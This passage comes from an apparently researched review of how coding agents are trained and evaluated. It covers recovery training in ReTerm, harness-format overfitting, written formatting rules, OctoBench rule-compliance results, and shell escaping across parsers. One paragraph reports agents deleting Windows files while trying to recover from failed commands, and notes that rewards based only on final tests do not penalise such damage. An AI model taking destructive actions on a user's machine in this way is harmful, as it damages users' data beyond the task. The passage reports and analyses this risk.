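The closest equivalent to error management training is to let a model fail and then practise repairing the damage. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt terminal tasks and saved the machine's state after each failure. A stronger model continued from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not why, and had to infer the cause from the history and the files. After removing poor repairs, they had about 10,000 examples.

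They used 6,000 tasks for imitation learning and the remaining 4,000 for reinforcement learning. In each reinforcement learning update, the model made 16 attempts at each of eight fresh tasks and 16 attempts to recover from each of two saved failures. In both cases, the task's final tests determined the reward.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | ReTerm-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 44.2 | 60.6 |
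| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20.2 | 34.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.2 | 58.4 |

The model also recovered more often than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, in all five categories of error that Xie and colleagues examined. They report that the improvement persisted in other harnesses.

Xie and colleagues argue that a model's own errors make better training material than errors researchers invent, because they match what the model does wrong. The evidence from people is less clear. Keith and Frese describe firefighters who studied stories containing other people's errors and later identified more problems than colleagues who had studied only success stories.

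An agent can do damage while trying to recover from an error, and the results of recovery training do not measure this risk. Several of the Windows deletions happened while an agent was trying to recover from a failed command. A reward that depends only on the final tests would not discourage such damage unless the tests checked for it. Xie and colleagues did remove example repairs that broke a task's explicit constraints. However, their training machine could return to a saved state after every attempt, which a user's laptop usually cannot do.

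### Training on many formats

Training a model on one format can hurt its performance in others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares ordinary Qwen models with versions trained for SWE-agent's harness. Each model had to write a missing function, either through the harness or by answering directly.

| Model | Success in the harness (%) | Success when answering directly (%) |
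|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0 | 52.92 |
| The same size, trained for SWE-agent | 24.51 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.59 | 64.07 |
| The same size, trained for SWE-agent | 39.62 | 66.57 |

Both models learned to use the harness, but the smaller one almost lost the ability to answer without it, while the larger one fully kept that ability. The smaller model's loss resembles a strong habit intrusion, and the difference suggests that smaller models are more vulnerable to it.

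An obvious remedy is to vary the tool-call format during training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on more tool-call templates, with the same amount of data, made a model better at following unfamiliar ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports robust performance across eight configurations of six harness families and describes this as consistent with the model's varied training data. Without a comparison to a version trained on less varied data, the cause is uncertain.

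*DCAS* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Four fine-tuned open models each did worse in at least one harness that was absent from their training, even though one of them had been trained on many formats. Another solved only 8.4 per cent of tasks in the harness OpenCode, which could not parse most of its tool calls. But Qwen3-32B without the added fine-tuning also ranged from 8.0 to 29.0 per cent across the four harnesses, so fine-tuning does not fully explain the variation. The Qwen report measured whether models followed a template, whereas *DCAS* measured whether they solved the problem. Varied training could help models follow a template without being enough to help them solve the problem.

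### Written rules and measured compliance

Developers also publish rules for matching output to its destination. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions call for Markdown by default, with a single piece of code or an email placed in a code block so that the user can copy it easily. When the output goes to a tool or a developer has specified a format, the model should use the required format and escape strings where necessary so that a program can parse the result.

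Anthropic's prompting guide advises developers to tell the model which format to use instead of which to avoid. It also says that a prompt's style can influence the style of the reply, so removing Markdown from the prompt may reduce it in the output.

The Model Spec states an aim and the guide gives advice, but neither measures how often models put backticks in the wrong place.

In related work, *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models obeyed the rules of a harness. The test has 217 coding tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. The rules come from system prompts, tool descriptions, project files and other sources. Language models judged each session against a list of yes-or-no checks, about 33 per task.

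The models passed 79.75 to 85.64 per cent of the checks, but met every requirement in only 9.66 to 28.11 per cent of tasks. Part of this gap arises because a single failed check fails the whole task. If each of 33 checks had an independent 85.64 per cent chance of success, fewer than 1 per cent of tasks would be perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 28.11 per cent perfectly, so its violations must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

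The harness also mattered, and its effect depended on the model. Opus 4.5 met every requirement in 28.39 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 40.17 per cent in Droid, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16.71 per cent in Claude Code and 7.78 per cent in Droid.

Ding and colleagues then told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again. The share of tasks with no violations rose by 7.2 to 16.8 percentage points, which suggests that some violations were slips that a reminder could correct. More than half of the tasks still contained a violation.

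Few of these results directly concern quoting, and the eight models are about a year old. None of them is from OpenAI, so OctoBench does not test whether models follow the Model Spec.

### Whether training carries over to other boundaries

No published study seems to have trained a model to write for one boundary between parsers and then tested it on a different one. The experiments with varied formats changed how a model calls its tools, but not how many parsers the command then passes through. QuoteBench showed that some models can adapt to a different wrapper when the prompt describes it, but Li and colleagues did not train them to do so.

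Keith and Frese's distinction between similar and structurally new tasks would be useful here. Suppose a developer trains a model on commands that pass through a second Bash shell. Running a command on a remote server through `ssh` would be a similar task, because the escaping rules are almost the same. Passing a command from PowerShell to cmd would be a structurally new task, because a backslash no longer escapes a quotation mark.

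A model that succeeds on the similar task may still fail on the new one, and the training could make its performance there worse. BashCoder-R1 was trained only on Bash, and a model rewarded many times for writing `\"` in Bash might use it more readily in PowerShell. To test this, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on a single boundary and another on several, using the same amount of data, and then test both on a boundary that was in neither training set. Half of the test prompts should name the new parsers and half should not, because a model may have learned to apply rules described in the prompt without learning to check which parsers are present.
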